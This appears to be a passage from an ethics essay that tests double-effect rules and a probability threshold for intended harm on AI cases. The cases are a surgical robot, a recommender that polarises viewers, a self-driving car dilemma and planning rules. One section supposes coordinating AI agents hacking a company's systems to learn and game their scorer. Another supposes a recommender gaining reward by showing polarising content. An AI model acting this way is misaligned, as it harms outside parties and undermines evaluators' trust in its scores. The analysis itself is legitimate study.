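| Loss of speech | About 0.03 | 0.99 | 0 | Counts | Counts |

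The patient will probably die, so the loss of speech is unlikely overall, but it passes the success test. The operation makes losing speech more likely, and this loss is not the opposite of the aim, since a patient can live without speech. The robot therefore obliquely intends it. Combining the two bad outcomes would hide this, because the comparative test would exclude "dead or unable to speak", which has a probability of 0.9997 with the operation and 1 without it.

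This verdict is acceptable if the rule allows for a justification. Ashton writes that a surgeon who causes great harm in a risky life-saving operation is not culpable, whether we call the harm directly or obliquely intended. The excuse must come from outside the theory of intent, for example from the defence of necessity, which can excuse intentional acts. Double effect cannot excuse the surgeon once the loss of speech counts as intended, because the operation then breaks the second condition.

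Surgeons already need such a justification for some directly intended harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a surgeon who amputates a limb to save a life while regretting the disability. It warns against reading double effect to mean that it is always wrong to intend harm as a means. Someone who accepts amputation on these grounds should have little trouble justifying the loss of speech, which is a lesser harm than the death it may prevent.

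### A recommender that polarises its viewers

A harm can also be nearly certain when the agent has no good reason for causing it. Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender that earns a reward of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and the recommender has inferred which from past behaviour. The user watches anything that fits this preference, but also watches addictive content of any kind, so the recommender can earn the reward by showing either.

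Their example does not include political effects, so suppose that addictive content makes a user more hostile to political opponents with probability 0.97. The user's preferred comedy or drama does so with probability 0.1, and the algorithm predicts both probabilities. If it shows addictive content, it directly intends the user to watch but does not directly intend the hostility, which has no effect on its reward. At C = 0.95, however, the hostility passes the action test, the success test and a comparison with the user's preferred programme.

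A ban on directly intended harm would allow this algorithm to choose either kind of content. Adding the threshold would make it choose the harmless kind, without reducing viewing. But if the algorithm could not determine which genre the user liked, guessing would yield an average reward of only 0.5, and obeying the threshold would halve its reward.

The threshold is unnecessary if the algorithm uses hostility to increase its reward. Suppose hostile users watch more the following week, and the algorithm's reward includes that week's viewing. If the algorithm shows addictive content to make users hostile, the hostility is a means and counts as directly intended, whatever its probability.

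Hostility, unlike the deaths on the plane, comes in degrees. Addictive content might make a user slightly more hostile with probability 0.97 but much more hostile with probability only 0.3. Whether the harm passes the threshold then depends on how much hostility the designer counts as harm, as well as on C. If a real recommender polarised people gradually over hundreds of videos, the verdict would also depend on whether one assessed a single recommendation or the whole series.

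### Agents that break into outside systems

A hypothetical case shows how the rules apply when many agents act together. Suppose a developer is testing a large group of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, and an automatic scorer marks their work. The agents coordinate through shared messages and break into another company's systems to find out how the scorer works.

The agents aim to understand the scorer, although they may want to do so only to score better. Entering the company's systems is a means to that aim, because they would have no reason to break in if someone gave them a full account of the scorer. The entry therefore counts as directly intended without any probability threshold. The trouble the intrusion causes the company, such as the work of investigating it, is a side effect because it does not help the agents understand the scorer.

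Whether the agents obliquely intend that trouble depends on how likely they think it is. An investigator could not learn from the agents' motive how likely they think the trouble is, whether each agent thinks the systems are real or part of the test, or whether it knows it has no permission to enter.

Those last two beliefs also affect direct intent. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, an agent that believes the company's systems are a simulation intends to enter them, but does not intend to break into a real company.

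The comparative test also runs into difficulty when several agents act together. Suppose one agent is certain the intrusion will harm the company but believes the others will succeed without its help. Joining in doesn't make the harm more likely, so the test clears that agent. If every agent believes the same, the test clears them all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar case in which each of many fishermen expects the others to overfish, so none is very blameworthy when the stocks collapse. They suggest also assessing the fishermen as a single agent, since together they could have prevented the collapse. Agents that coordinate an attack through shared messages are good candidates for the same assessment.

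### Using the threshold to restrict plans

Ashton suggests that an agent could use the definition of oblique intent to restrict its own planning. Such an agent would discard any plan under which it would obliquely intend a harm on the designer's list. The comparison below assumes that C is 0.95, that the rule includes the comparative test, and that the list covers death, injury, polarisation and unauthorised entry.

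| Plan | Ban on directly intended harm | Ban that adds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing a plane for the insurance | Allows | Blocks |
| Addictive content that polarises with probability 0.97 | Allows | Blocks |
| Breaking into a company's systems to study a scorer | Blocks | Blocks |
| A quarry blast that kills a passer-by with probability 0.9 | Allows | Allows |
| An operation that will cost a surviving patient their speech | Allows | Blocks |
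| Diverting the trolley from five people onto one | Allows | Blocks |
| Amputating a leg to save a life | Blocks | Blocks |

The first two rows support adding the threshold, while the operation and the trolley count against it. The amputation shows that the narrower ban also needs exceptions, because it blocks useful acts in which harm is the means. Neither ban stops the quarry blast, so preventing it requires a separate limit on risk.

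Ashton points out that an autonomous vehicle that did everything possible to avoid bad outcomes might never leave the garage. A threshold of 0.95 would not keep it there, because no ordinary journey is nearly certain to hurt anyone. The threshold causes problems in emergencies, when every option is dangerous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such an emergency, taken from Patrick Lin. A self-driving car on a cliff road comes round a corner and meets a school bus in its lane. Suppose driving off the road has a 0.97 probability of killing the car's one passenger, and braking has a 0.9 probability of causing a collision that kills 20 children. At C = 0.95, the rule blocks driving off the road and allows braking, even though braking causes 18 deaths on average and driving off the road causes about one.

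Lowering C to 0.85 would not help. Without the comparative test, the rule would block both plans and leave the car no permitted action. With the comparative test, and braking as the default, the rule would allow braking again, because comparing braking with itself shows no increase in the children's risk of death. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that trolley cases can settle what the car should do, since a bystander at a switch has no special duty to anyone, whereas a car may have duties to its passengers. But if the designers decide that the car should spare the children, the threshold will stop it from doing so.

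A planning rule also has to cover more than the next step. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a track with two switches. The first turns the trolley away from one person and towards five, and the second can then send it onto an empty track. If the forecast leaves out the agent's plan to throw the second switch, throwing the first looks almost certain to kill five people, and the rule would block a plan that kills nobody.

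Looking only at the next step can also excuse harm. Ashton warns that an algorithm might deliberately reduce its future options to one so that a definition of intention that requires a choice would not apply. Suppose a delivery vehicle turns into a narrow lane full of parked bicycles, where it can neither stop nor reverse. Once there, it has no alternative that would spare the bicycles, so under the comparative test it did not intend to crush them. The test has to apply to the decision to enter the lane, when the vehicle could still have taken another road.

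Designers could recover many of the useful actions by sending blocked plans to a second check. This could be the fourth condition of double effect, which requires a serious enough reason for the harm. The encyclopedia suggests also requiring people to minimise the harm and consider less harmful alternatives. It cites Michael Walzer's argument that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. The recommender would fail this check whenever it could earn as much by showing users what they like. The surgeon would pass if no safer operation was available.

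The plane's owner would fail the check because an insurance payout is not a serious enough reason to kill anyone. The check cannot rely on his own utilities, since he values the money more than the lives, so someone else has to decide how much each harm matters. A person can review the surgeon's plan before the operation, but there is no time for a review when a car meets a bus on a cliff road, so the car's designers have to decide in advance how many lives would justify a near-certain death.
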